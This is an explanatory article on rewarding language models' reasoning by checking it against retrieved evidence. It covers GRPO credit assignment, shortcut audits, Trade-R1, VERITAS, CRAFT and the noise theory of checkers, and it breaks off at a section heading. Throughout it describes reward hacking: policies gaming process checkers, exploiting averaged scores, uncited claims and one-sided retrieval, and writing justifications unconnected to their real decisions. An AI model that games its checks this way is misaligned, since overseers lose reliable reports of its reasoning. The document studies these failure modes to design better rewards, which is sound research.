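# Checking a language model's reasoning against retrieved evidence before rewarding it

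## Why correct outcomes can reward unsound reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and an update to the model's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often the result is the easiest thing to score, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or whether a trade made money. But a model can reach a good result through a false step, a guess or an invented fact, and the update then makes the bad reasoning more likely too. One remedy is to retrieve documents relevant to the question, check whether they agree with the written reasoning and the decision, and adjust the reward accordingly. Training then also rewards passing this check, which the model may learn to do without reasoning any better.

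### From one prompt to an update

Suppose a language model is being trained on a school problem that asks what twelve pens cost if three cost 2 euros. The model, called the policy, writes several complete outputs, or rollouts, for this prompt. Each rollout contains a reasoning trace, which is the reasoning the policy writes down, and a decision, which here is a number. In one of four rollouts, the policy divides twelve by three, multiplies by two and gets 8. In another, it subtracts 4 from 12 for no stated reason and also gets 8. The other two rollouts end in 24 and 18. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or its result, so the first two rollouts each receive 1 and the other two receive 0.

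A common algorithm for turning such rewards into an update is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If rollout *i* earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In the pen example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two right answers get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. GRPO then gives every token (word or word fragment) in a rollout that rollout's advantage, so the unexplained subtraction gets +1, the same as the division. It raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each update and a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, but neither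 depends on whether a step is sound.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the only reward comes at the end, the decisive step and the filler words receive identical credit. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that an answer check is reliable for judging the answer but poor at locating the steps that deserve credit or blame. Correct steps can also be penalized. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) describes a correct intermediate sum that becomes less likely because the rollout containing it ended in a wrong answer.

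Dividing by the standard deviation gives right answers a larger advantage on hard problems. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a share *p* of successes in the group, a right answer has the advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 1 at one success in two and about 2.6 at one success in eight, so a lucky guess on a problem the policy cannot solve is reinforced more strongly than a sound solution to an easy one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this inflation for prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. When every rollout fails, all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

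Flawed steps do not always become more common. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) points out that they also occur in failed rollouts, often more frequently, so their total feedback should be negative. When the advantages are added up, the net push on a step is proportional to the success rate of the rollouts that contain it minus the success rate of the whole group. An unsound step is therefore reinforced if rollouts containing it succeed more often than the policy's other attempts at that prompt. This rarely happens on easy problems but may happen on hard ones, where sound derivations mostly fail. Training results also differ from the theory, since *Gradient Coupling* reports that repetitive actions in agent tasks persisted through training and that the policy became more confident in some of them.

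A second qualification is that when rollouts begin with the same tokens, GRPO in effect gives that shared opening its own step-level reward, as *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves. This reward can be negative even in a rollout that earned a high reward overall, but it still comes entirely from final answers.

All of this assumes an exact reward, where 8 is always the right price. Even then the reasoning can be wrong. In a case from *ContextRL* (2026), a model described two facing south poles as attracting and still chose the correct option. Other rewards are verifiable but noisy. Anyone can look up a stock's return, but a gain may owe more to luck than to analysis, as Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe of training on market returns in *Trade-R1*. If eight rollouts pick stocks at random, their returns will differ, and those above the group's average will get positive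 advantages. Market returns can therefore reward bad decisions as well as unsound reasoning, whereas a maths reward requires the right answer.

### Right answers by the wrong method

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) gives an idea of how common this is. The audit collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competition-level sets and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and did not mention shortcuts.

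The audit counted a correct solution as a shortcut if it replaced a step that the problem was designed to test, the replacement bypassed the ability in question (a legitimate alternative method did not count), and the written reasoning failed to establish the answer independently. Trying out candidates was a shortcut in some solutions but not in others. One model, asked to identify a thallium salt, recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it matched the given metal content of 81%. The audit classed this as a shortcut because the model never computed the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%). Another solution also tried a candidate metal, iron, but it passed because it had first derived an equation relating the masses, which it then used to exclude the rivals.

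The verdicts came from a panel of three LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's output. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and no model judged its own solutions. For calibration, experts with doctorates in the three fields labelled 300 solutions. The panel agreed with them in 75.4% of cases. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

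| Model | Correct answers (%) | Shortcuts among all solutions (%) | Shortcuts among correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 |
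| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 |

The last column matters most for training because an outcome reward would reward those solutions. The gap between the strongest and weakest models supports Ren and colleagues' reading that the share rises steeply as models weaken, but GPT-5.2 has a slightly lower share than GPT-5.5 at less than half the accuracy. The effect of difficulty is clearer. Across all solutions, right and wrong, shortcuts made up 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

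Ren and colleagues call these levels lower bounds because, on the labelled sample, the panel missed 40 shortcuts and raised only 32 false alarms. But they had deliberately filled that sample with suspicious solutions, and false alarms affect the estimate more where shortcuts are rarer. They also reweighted an earlier single judge's verdicts to allow for the sampling. The estimates for three strong models still rose, from 31% to about 37% in mathematics and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry. This correction covers all solutions, not only those with correct answers, so the share of shortcuts among correct answers could be higher or lower than the published figure.

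Some shortcuts are sound. Asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, one model took the sixth root, searched the numbers nearby and multiplied until a product matched. The audit counts this as a shortcut because the problem called for a number-theoretic derivation. But the reasoning is valid, because a number has only one prime factorisation and so no other primes could be the answer. The audit measures departures from the intended method, and rewarding an unknown share of them would do no harm.

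Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on outcomes caused the shortcuts, because if the reward depends on matching the final answer, guessing and then verifying always beats giving up. They ran no training experiment to test this, and their comparison of model versions is mixed evidence. Shortcut rates fell across successive GPT and Gemini releases, but Claude Opus's rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4%, then rose to 35.2% with version 4.8. Releases differ in much besides their rewards, so the comparison can't confirm the conjecture or rule it out.

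### Scoring the reasoning as well

Older, smaller experiments compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found similar final-answer errors under both. However, 12.4% of the correct answers had wrong steps behind them when a model started from a few worked examples and trained on final answers, compared with 3.8% when a model received feedback on its steps. The ranges between human raters overlap for these two figures, and the outcome-only figure dropped to 3.7% when training began from a model that had already learned to imitate human solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 human labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step. The PRM picked out correct solutions better than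 a model trained on final answers, but the study did not use it to train a policy.

A process score is a number that rates a reasoning trace, either step by step or as a whole. The output of a process reward model (PRM) is one example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right final answer. The second kind can score an unsound step highly if such steps tend to lead to correct answers.

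A reader can check a step of algebra from the trace alone, but needs outside evidence to check a claim about a company's debt or a drug's side effects. A search component retrieves the passages most relevant to the claim, and a checker compares the claim with them to produce the process score. The checker may be an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another. Given "sales rose 8% in the second quarter", it should accept "sales grew" and reject "profits grew". The checker may also be an LLM judge, which can read longer passages and explain its verdict.

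Training can use the score in several ways. A blend adds it to the outcome reward. A gate makes the outcome reward depend on it, for instance by granting the reward only when the score passes a threshold. Selection uses the score to choose which rollouts to train on and leaves their rewards unchanged. Suppose a checker gives the sound pen solution a score of 1 and the other three rollouts 0. A blend that adds half the score turns the rewards into 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the rollout with the baseless subtraction still has a positive advantage of about 0.58. Under a gate, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and that rollout's advantage is −0.58. Selection could drop the rollout, so that the update neither strengthens nor weakens it.

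These numbers hold only if the checker recognises the bad step. If it accepts unsound reasoning, which is a false pass, the rollout still collects its full reward under a gate. Such errors are more serious in training than in a one-off test, because training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called gaming, or reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to the compression of a complicated aim into a simple score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same even though the fabricated one can be easier to produce.

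### Evidence support and causal reliance

Reasoning can fail in two ways that a single process score may not distinguish. It can lack evidence support, meaning that the claims in the reasoning trace don't follow from the retrieved texts. It can also lack causal reliance, in which case the decision would stay the same even if the trace changed. A policy can have either property without the other because the trace need not be the computation that produced the decision.

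A policy might read a company report to decide whether to buy the stock. According to the report, sales rose and debt fell. The policy repeats both facts accurately in its reasoning trace and recommends buying. Although the report supports this trace, the recommendation doesn't depend on it. The policy learned during training that this particular stock goes up, and it would recommend buying even if someone replaced the trace with one about falling sales.

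Suppose the policy writes that the company has won a large government contract, which appears nowhere in the report, and recommends buying for that reason. Deleting the sentence about the contract changes the recommendation to "hold". The decision therefore relies on the trace, but the evidence does not support the claim about the contract.

A checker that compares texts can catch the invented contract, but it can't detect the first problem, because the report, the trace and the decision all agree, and the recommendation follows from the facts cited. Detecting that problem requires altering the trace and seeing whether the decision changes. A reward for agreement with the evidence can therefore teach a policy to write better-sourced justifications for decisions that it makes on other grounds.

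## How written reasoning is checked against retrieved evidence

To check reasoning against evidence, a program has to divide the policy's output into parts, collect the evidence, score how well the parts and the evidence agree, and combine the scores into a single process score. The choices at each stage determine which errors can lower that score. Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues' method for training a language model to pick stocks, includes all these stages. Methods for question answering and medicine follow the same outline but compare different parts of the output or use different checkers.

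### Collecting the evidence

Each Trade-R1 prompt describes one trading day through company and economic news, price movements put into words, and interviews with executives. Another paragraph assigns the policy one of fifteen investment styles, such as the "dividend detective", who looks for companies that can sustain high payouts. Prompts average almost 30,000 tokens. In the one rollout that Sun and colleagues print, the policy reasons first and then lists five stocks to buy. Tags separate the two parts, so a program can tell the reasoning from the decision.

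Trade-R1 takes all its evidence from this same prompt, picking out the passages that concern the chosen stocks rather than searching the web or a database. The check can therefore show that the policy misread or invented something, but it can't add facts that the policy never had. Sun and colleagues give two reasons for not handing the judge the whole prompt: language models tend to overlook or invent details when they read long texts, and long texts take more time and money to judge. The cost adds up because the judge has to score eight rollouts for every prompt.

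The program first uses string matching to find every place in the prompt that mentions a chosen stock. An embedding model called BGE-M3 then converts the passages around these mentions, and the policy's output, into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program keeps only the passages most similar to the output, which reduces the judge's input to about 10,000 tokens and halves the evaluation time per training step. Sun and colleagues do not publish how many passages are kept or the judge's instructions, so other researchers would have trouble reproducing the scores.

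### Scoring one stock pick

The judge, a language model called Doubao-seed-1.8, compares the evidence *E*, the reasoning trace *c* and the decision *d* in pairs. One score measures whether the evidence supports the claims in the trace, another whether the decision follows from the trace, and another whether the decision fits the evidence. The process score *s* is their plain average:

$$s = \frac{1}{3}\left(S_{E\leftrightarrow c} + S_{c\leftrightarrow d} + S_{E\leftrightarrow d}\right)$$

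Suppose the policy must find troubled companies that are recovering, and it picks Brennick, a toolmaker made up for this example. According to three passages in the prompt, Brennick's sales rose 12% last quarter, its debt fell from $400 million to $310 million, and a customer that accounts for 30% of its sales will leave at the end of the year. A fourth passage covers a new steel tariff but does not name Brennick. The policy writes that sales are up, debt has fallen by more than a fifth, and a new chief executive arrived in March. It concludes that the recovery is under way and recommends buying.

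String matching finds the three passages that name Brennick but misses the one about the tariff. If the program keeps only two, it will probably keep those on sales and debt, because the policy's output discusses sales and debt but not the customer. The judge then finds support for two claims but none for the one about the new chief executive, and might score the match between evidence and reasoning at 0.6. The recommendation follows from the trace (1.0) and fits the two passages (0.8), so the process score is 0.8. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time, and their scores are also invented.

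| Invented case | Evidence and reasoning | Reasoning and decision | Evidence and decision | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invented claim, "buy" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Same trace, but "sell" | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.0 |
| Every reason invented, "buy" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.0 |
| One invented claim, "buy", and the judge also reads about the lost customer | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

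Comparing the evidence directly with the decision is useful even though the trace already connects the two, as the last row shows. The policy left out the lost customer, but its claims about sales and debt are still true and its recommendation still follows from the trace, so the other two scores stay the same. Only the score for the direct comparison reflects the omission, and it can do so only if the passage about the lost customer was retrieved.

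Averaging lets good scores make up for a bad one. When every reason is invented, the process score is still 0.6, because the decision to buy follows from those reasons and happens to fit the evidence. Sun and colleagues argue that an output gets a high score only if it passes all three comparisons. That is true near the top of the scale, where an average of 0.9 requires each score to be at least 0.7, but not in the middle. Using the lowest score instead of the average would stop good scores from offsetting a bad one, but one mistake by the judge could then ruin the score of a sound rollout. Each rollout also gets only one set of scores, so four well-argued picks can hide a poor fifth one.

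Real traces are harder to score than Brennick's. In the rollout that Sun and colleagues print, the policy has the style of a "turnaround specialist", who looks for distressed companies with new managers and falling debt. The policy repeatedly writes that the prompt contains nothing about new managers or debt for the companies it is considering. It still recommends buying five of them, including Webtoon and CoreWeave, mostly because their results or forecasts beat analysts' expectations.

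The printed rollout has no scores, and it isn't obvious what they should be. The trace copies most of the figures correctly, which should count as support. The recommendation follows from the trace's statement that good results may signal a turnaround, but not from its statement that the required facts are missing. A judge would also need to know the investment style to see the problem, but string matching would not retrieve the paragraph describing that style because it contains no company name.

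### The links that VERITAS and CRAFT test

A policy that runs its own searches produces a longer chain to check. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents VERITAS, a method for training such policies to answer factual questions. The policy writes a thought, sends a query to a search engine and reads the retrieved text, repeating these steps until it gives an answer. VERITAS defines a test for each transition that the policy makes between these parts.

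*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a method that begins after retrieval. The model being trained receives a question and a fixed set of documents, some of which look useful but are irrelevant. In the full version of CRAFT, the model must write, in order, a plan of sub-questions, the numbers of the documents it will rely on, its reasoning with citations, and the answer. Simpler versions leave out the plan, the document list or both, along with their tests.

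| Method | Link | Condition for passing | Checker during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Thought to search query | The query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding thought raises | None |
| VERITAS | Retrieved text to thought | The next thought summarises the text, combines its facts or draws a valid conclusion from it | Trained scorer |
| VERITAS | Thought to answer | The answer follows from the last thought | Search for the answer's words |
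| CRAFT | Plan to reasoning | The reasoning addresses the planned sub-questions in order | LLM judge |
| CRAFT | Declared documents to reasoning | The reasoning cites at least one document and none outside the declared list | LLM judge |
| CRAFT | Reasoning to answer | The answer is a logical conclusion of the reasoning | LLM judge |
| CRAFT | Document text to claims | The cited documents support the claims | LLM judge |

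A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Zhou and colleagues describe a search policy that often did not use the documents it had just received. In one trace, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately searched again. The query follows from that thought, but the thought does not use the retrieved text.

Zhou and colleagues reward the policy for using what it retrieves, but not for writing a query that follows from its preceding thought. They left that link out of training because the policies they had examined, especially their own starting point, already did well on it, and because each additional reward makes training slower and harder to tune.

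CRAFT averages the results of its tests, as Trade-R1 does. The full version has four tests, each scored 0 or 1. A single unsupported claim makes a trace fail the test on document text, but the trace still scores 0.75 if it passes the other three. For evaluation after training, Liu and colleagues use a stricter, separate yes-or-no verdict on the whole trace. A policy can therefore earn most of the process score for traces that fail the final evaluation.

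Unlike Trade-R1, neither method compares the retrieved text directly with the answer, so both would be more likely to miss an omission like that of Brennick's lost customer. CRAFT partly compensates with a reward that doesn't involve the judge. The makers of its question sets marked which documents each answer requires, and a program compares the policy's declared list with theirs. An exact match earns 1, any partial overlap 0.5, and no overlap 0. A policy that declares every document can't cite anything outside its list, but it earns only 0.5. This comparison isn't possible for stock picking, because nobody has marked which passages in a day's market news a sound decision requires.

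### Entailment models, LLM judges and trained scorers

Entailment models are suited to complete statements, not search queries or one-word answers. Zhou and colleagues tried such a model for checking whether a thought supports the query that follows it. They added an LLM judge because strict entailment can reject a query that the thought motivates only implicitly. When the entailment model checked the answer against the last thought, it often rejected answers that fitted the thought, apparently because the answers were so short. For one policy, it accepted 58% of the answers, while a search for the answer's words in the last thought accepted 81%.

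VERITAS uses this word search in training. The search takes almost no compute but, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, it rejects an answer that the thought expresses in different words. It can also accept an answer that the thought rules out. For example, the thought "it can't have been Marie Curie" would pass as support for the answer "Marie Curie" because it contains the name.

An LLM judge can check any of the links, because a prompt can spell out what to look for, but it is slower. CRAFT's judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, occupies four of the eight processors that Liu and colleagues use and takes five to seven seconds per call. It lengthened the training of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 9.6 to 11.7 hours, even though most of the judging ran alongside other computations.

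The prompt given to a judge may also be less strict than the definition it is meant to apply. VERITAS defines the link from retrieved text to thought as a valid summary, synthesis or deduction, but under its printed prompt the judge only decides whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A thought that quotes a passage and then draws the wrong conclusion from it arguably meets that standard. A high score on this link is therefore better evidence that the policy read the text than that it reasoned correctly from it.

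A smaller model can learn to imitate the judge's verdicts. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 samples from rollouts of a search policy. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of the labels and kept the rest for testing. This model replaces Claude as the scorer during the policy's training, which makes scoring every rollout affordable. Because it learned from Claude's answers to the loosely worded question, it also learned the looser standard.

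Process reward models are trained scorers too. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, train one for medical questions. At the end of each step, the model chooses between a plus for a sound step and a minus for a flawed one. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the values that the network assigns to the two symbols, the step's score is

$$P(+) = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

and a score below 0.5 marks the step as flawed. The training data consist of 6,870 questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and a deliberately corrupted one. The training objective covers only the choice between plus and minus, so the model learns to grade steps, not to write them.

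In one corrupted chain, the fifth step contains an invented laboratory result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release. The eighth and ninth steps rely on this result, yet the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called immature teratoma. A step-by-step scorer can show where the invented result first appears, whereas Trade-R1's three scores could only show that something in the trace lacks support.

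The scorer that Zheng and colleagues trained judges the steps using only the question and the reasoning. They took its training objective from Med-PRM, an earlier medical method that adds retrieved evidence to the check. Retrieval helps with general claims, such as what a high AFP level means. But a textbook can't show whether anyone measured this patient's AFP, and a passage on how to interpret the test might even make an invented result look better supported. Catching an invented result requires the patient's record, because retrieving more text helps little if none of it could contradict the claim.

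### What agreement between texts leaves open

Ranking passages by their similarity to the policy's output favours passages on the subjects that the output covers, so the ranking is more likely to drop contrary evidence on other subjects. This matters most for companies with many mentions. In the prompt that Sun and colleagues print, each recommended company appears in about one sentence of news, so the ranking has little to discard. String matching causes a more general problem because it excludes news that affects a company without naming it, however many passages the program keeps. A separate search for reasons against each decision would help, but the published procedure has none, and the extra passages would reduce the savings that retrieval was meant to bring.

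The omission can be worse when the policy selects its own evidence. VERITAS compares each thought with text retrieved by the policy's queries. A policy that favors one answer can search for texts that mention it, use them accurately and pass every test. Rewarding correct answers counteracts this in question answering, because one-sided searches often lead to wrong answers. This safeguard is weaker in stock picking, where a poorly researched purchase may still make money.

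In CRAFT, the policy can't add documents, but it chooses which ones to cite. The published procedure checks each claim that cites a declared document against that document's text, but doesn't specify what happens to a claim without a citation. Taken literally, it would let the policy leave the citation off a doubtful claim, as long as it cites a document elsewhere in its reasoning. The judge may be stricter in practice, because it is a language model that reads the whole trace, not a program that follows the procedure line by line.

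A trace can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Zheng and colleagues give the example of medical reasoning that overlooks an allergy. Every sentence about the illness and the drug may be well supported, so a checker that examines only the written claims will find nothing to reject. They construct test cases of this kind by deleting safety checks and necessary intermediate steps from sound chains. CRAFT compares the plan with the reasoning, which would reveal a planned step that the policy skipped, but not a step that was also missing from the plan.

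Evidence support is also a less reliable sign of correctness when the source itself is wrong. The prompt that Sun and colleagues print describes a 2.8% rebound in a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index on the morning of 12 August 2025, from a low of $572.48 to $578.40, but those prices imply a rise of only 1.0%. A policy that repeats the 2.8% agrees with the evidence, while one that calculates the correct figure may appear to contradict it. Interviews with executives pose a similar problem, because a trace can accurately report a manager's optimistic forecast that turns out to be wrong.

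The judge can find agreement even when the answer is wrong. The smallest policy trained with CRAFT, which has half a billion parameters, got no exact answers on one set of questions when it wrote traces without a plan, but the judge still accepted 91% of those traces.

None of these comparisons tests causal reliance, so all three Trade-R1 scores can be high for a decision that the policy made on other grounds. CRAFT requires the policy to name its documents, then reason, then answer, but the model may have settled on the answer before it starts writing the plan. Liu and colleagues therefore claim to measure only whether the written trace is consistent and supported by the documents, not whether it reveals the computation that led to the answer.

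## What theory says a check can do to a noisy reward

The effect of a check in training depends on how often it accepts sound reasoning and how often it accepts unsound reasoning. While both rates stay fixed, we can calculate how much the check helps with simple probability. But the rates also depend on what the policy writes, so training can change them even if the checker stays the same.

### Sound and unsound reasoning among rewarded rollouts

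Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a short formula for the problem in *Beyond Correctness: Harmonizing Process and Outcome Rewards through RL Training*, which shares its main title with the VERITAS paper but describes a different method, PROF. Suppose that a share *a* of the policy's rollouts is sound and always earns a reward of 1, while unsound rollouts earn it with a small probability *e*. The expected reward is then

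$$E[r] \approx a + e(1-a)$$

If *a* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.1, a hundred rollouts include 20 sound ones, which all succeed, and 80 unsound ones, of which 8 succeed by luck. The expected reward is 0.28, and 29% of the rewarded rollouts are unsound.

Ye and colleagues argue that the lucky successes bias the update, because the policy can raise its reward without reasoning any better. This is possible only if *e* can change, since with *e* fixed the reward rises only when *a* does. *e* can change because it is an average over many kinds of unsound reasoning, and a policy can raise it by moving to the kinds that succeed more often, such as recognising a type of question and recalling its usual answer. In the example, raising *e* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.08 to the expected reward, almost as much as the 0.09 added by raising *a* from 0.2 to 0.3.

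Now suppose that a checker passes sound rollouts at a rate *t* and unsound ones at a rate *f*, and that only rollouts that pass keep their reward. Before the check, the odds of sound reasoning among rewarded rollouts, meaning the number of sound ones for each unsound one, are *a* divided by *e*(1 − *a*). After the check, they are

$$\frac{a\,t}{e(1-a)\,f} = \frac{a}{e(1-a)} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The check therefore multiplies the odds by *t/f*. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, it keeps on average 18 of the 20 sound rollouts and 2.4 of the 8 lucky ones. The odds triple from 2.5 to 7.5, and the unsound share falls from 29% to 12%. A stricter checker helps only if it rejects proportionally more unsound rollouts than sound ones.

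Drawing more rollouts doesn't change this ratio. Sampling until a rollout passes will eventually produce a pass, but the chance that the passing rollout is sound stays the same. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the same limit for programs that a model rewrites until they pass faulty tests.

Both rates have to be measured on rollouts that earned a reward. A flawed solution with the right answer may look more convincing than one with the wrong answer, so an *f* measured on all flawed solutions can be too low. Ye and colleagues report figures for solutions with right answers, 26% of which Claude judged to be flawed. Dropping the half with the lowest process scores removed 66% of the flawed solutions, which implies a *t/f* of about 1.6 and means that 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed.

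### How the check affects the speed of learning

The ratio describes which rollouts keep their reward, but GRPO also compares them with those that don't. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how this comparison changes a policy when the reward is 0 or 1 and sometimes wrong. If the reward is simply the checker's verdict, a sound rollout earns *t* on average and an unsound one earns *f*. For large groups, the gap between their average advantages is

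$$\frac{t-f}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of sound and one kind of unsound output, the unsound share *u* changes over training time τ according to

$$\frac{du}{d\tau} = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Unsound reasoning dies out if *t* is greater than *f* and takes over if *t* is smaller. The condition is the same as *t/f* being above or below 1, but the two measures can rank checkers differently. A checker with a *t* of 0.1 and an *f* of 0.01 has a ratio of 10 and a difference of only 0.09. It lets through very little unsound reasoning, but it also rejects most sound reasoning, so the policy learns slowly.

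Rad and colleagues conclude that errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as *t* stays above *f*. When they added random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about the predicted point. But the rule is only approximate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that wrong acceptances do more damage than wrong rejections even when *t* − *f* is the same. They also cite a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although *t* − *f* was still 0.4.

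The gap formula also shows where a check is most useful. In an invented example, a fifth of the rollouts are sound, *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. In a maths task, sound rollouts always succeed and unsound ones succeed 10% of the time. In a stock-picking task, 55% of sound rollouts and 50% of unsound ones make money. The gate gives a reward of 1 if a rollout succeeds and passes the check, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the gap in average advantage for each task, assuming that passing the check is independent of success among sound rollouts and among unsound ones.

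| Task | Outcome alone | Check alone | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.00 | 1.22 | 2.16 |
| Stock picking | 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.83 |

The gate adds little in maths, because the answer already separates sound from unsound rollouts quite well. In stock picking, the gate widens the gap between sound and unsound rollouts about eightfold. The check alone widens it even more, because the gate also requires a profit, which depends partly on luck. But a policy trained on the check alone would not be rewarded for picking profitable stocks, and its entire reward would depend on a checker that it might learn to fool.

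### Trade-R1's reward formulas

Stock returns can be negative, which makes it harder to combine them with a process score. In Trade-R1, the return *r* is the amount by which the chosen stocks beat a market index over ten trading days, after trading costs. The process score *s* runs from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues propose two ways to combine them and compare the second with a plain product:

- **Fixed:** *r* + 2*s*
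- **Dynamic:** *r*(0.5 + *s*) for a gain and *r*(2 − *s*) for a loss
- **Product:** *rs*

The fixed rule is a blend. Under the dynamic rule, a better score enlarges a gain and reduces the penalty for a loss.

The table compares four invented rollouts for the same prompt. Two gain 4 percentage points and two lose 4, and each pair has one rollout with well-supported reasoning (*s* = 0.9) and one with mostly invented reasoning (*s* = 0.1). Returns are in percentage points, which fits Sun and colleagues' remark that the coefficient of 2 balances the magnitudes of the two terms. If a 4% return counted as 0.04, the score would far outweigh it. The last column adds a hard gate that sets the reward to the return if *s* is at least 0.5 and to zero otherwise. Each cell shows the reward, with the GRPO advantage in brackets.

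| Rollout | *r* | *s* | Return only | Fixed | Dynamic | Product | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, gains | +4 | 0.9 | 4.0 (1.00) | 5.8 (1.18) | 5.6 (1.26) | 3.6 (1.41) | 4.0 (1.41) |
| Unsound, gains | +4 | 0.1 | 4.0 (1.00) | 4.2 (0.78) | 2.4 (0.65) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| Sound, loses | −4 | 0.9 | −4.0 (−1.00) | −2.2 (−0.78) | −4.4 (−0.65) | −3.6 (−1.41) | −4.0 (−1.41) |
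| Unsound, loses | −4 | 0.1 | −4.0 (−1.00) | −3.8 (−1.18) | −7.6 (−1.26) | −0.4 (−0.16) | 0.0 (0.00) |

The product works as intended on gains, but on losses it favors unsound reasoning. Multiplying −4 by a low score brings it close to zero, so the losing rollout with invented reasoning gets a much higher reward than the one with sound reasoning. If the group contained only these two rollouts, the unsound one would have an advantage of +1 and the sound one −1. A policy that predicts a loss can therefore increase its reward by reasoning badly, and Sun and colleagues did find lower scores on losing trades after training with the product.

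A hard gate has the same flaw, because a reward of zero is worse than a gain but better than a loss. One solution is to assign the group's lowest reward, instead of zero, to rollouts that fail the check. In the example, the rewards would be 4, −4, −4 and −4, and the lucky winner's advantage would drop to −0.58. But a checker's mistake would then lower the reward of a sound, profitable rollout far more.

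When gains and losses are equally common, as here, the product and the hard gate don't favour sound reasoning, because sound and unsound rollouts both have an advantage of zero when averaged over the gain and the loss. Sound rollouts are ahead by an average of 0.39 under the fixed rule and 0.61 under the dynamic rule, but this order depends on the size of the returns. Raising the score from 0 to 1 always adds 2 under the fixed rule, whereas under the dynamic rule it adds the absolute value of the return. So the fixed rule gives reasoning more weight when returns are less than 2 points either way.

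Neither of Sun and colleagues' rules stops the update from reinforcing the lucky winner, whose advantage is still 0.65 under the dynamic rule. The dynamic rule keeps every gain positive and every loss negative whatever the score, so invented reasoning that makes money always gets a higher reward than sound reasoning that loses money. The fixed rule can reverse that order when the returns are close. A rollout that loses half a point with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.3, compared with 0.7 for one that gains half a point with a score of 0.1.

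The dynamic rule also works differently once the policy has learned to get high scores. At a score of 1, gains count 1.5 times and losses count once. If every rollout scores 1, their rewards differ only because their returns differ. The rule then also favours volatile stocks. A stock equally likely to gain or lose 4 points has an average reward of +1, although its average return is zero. At a score of 0.1, the same stock has an average reward of −2.6. The rule therefore rewards volatile choices more when a policy has learned to satisfy the judge than when it hasn't.

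### Does the dynamic rule reduce noise?

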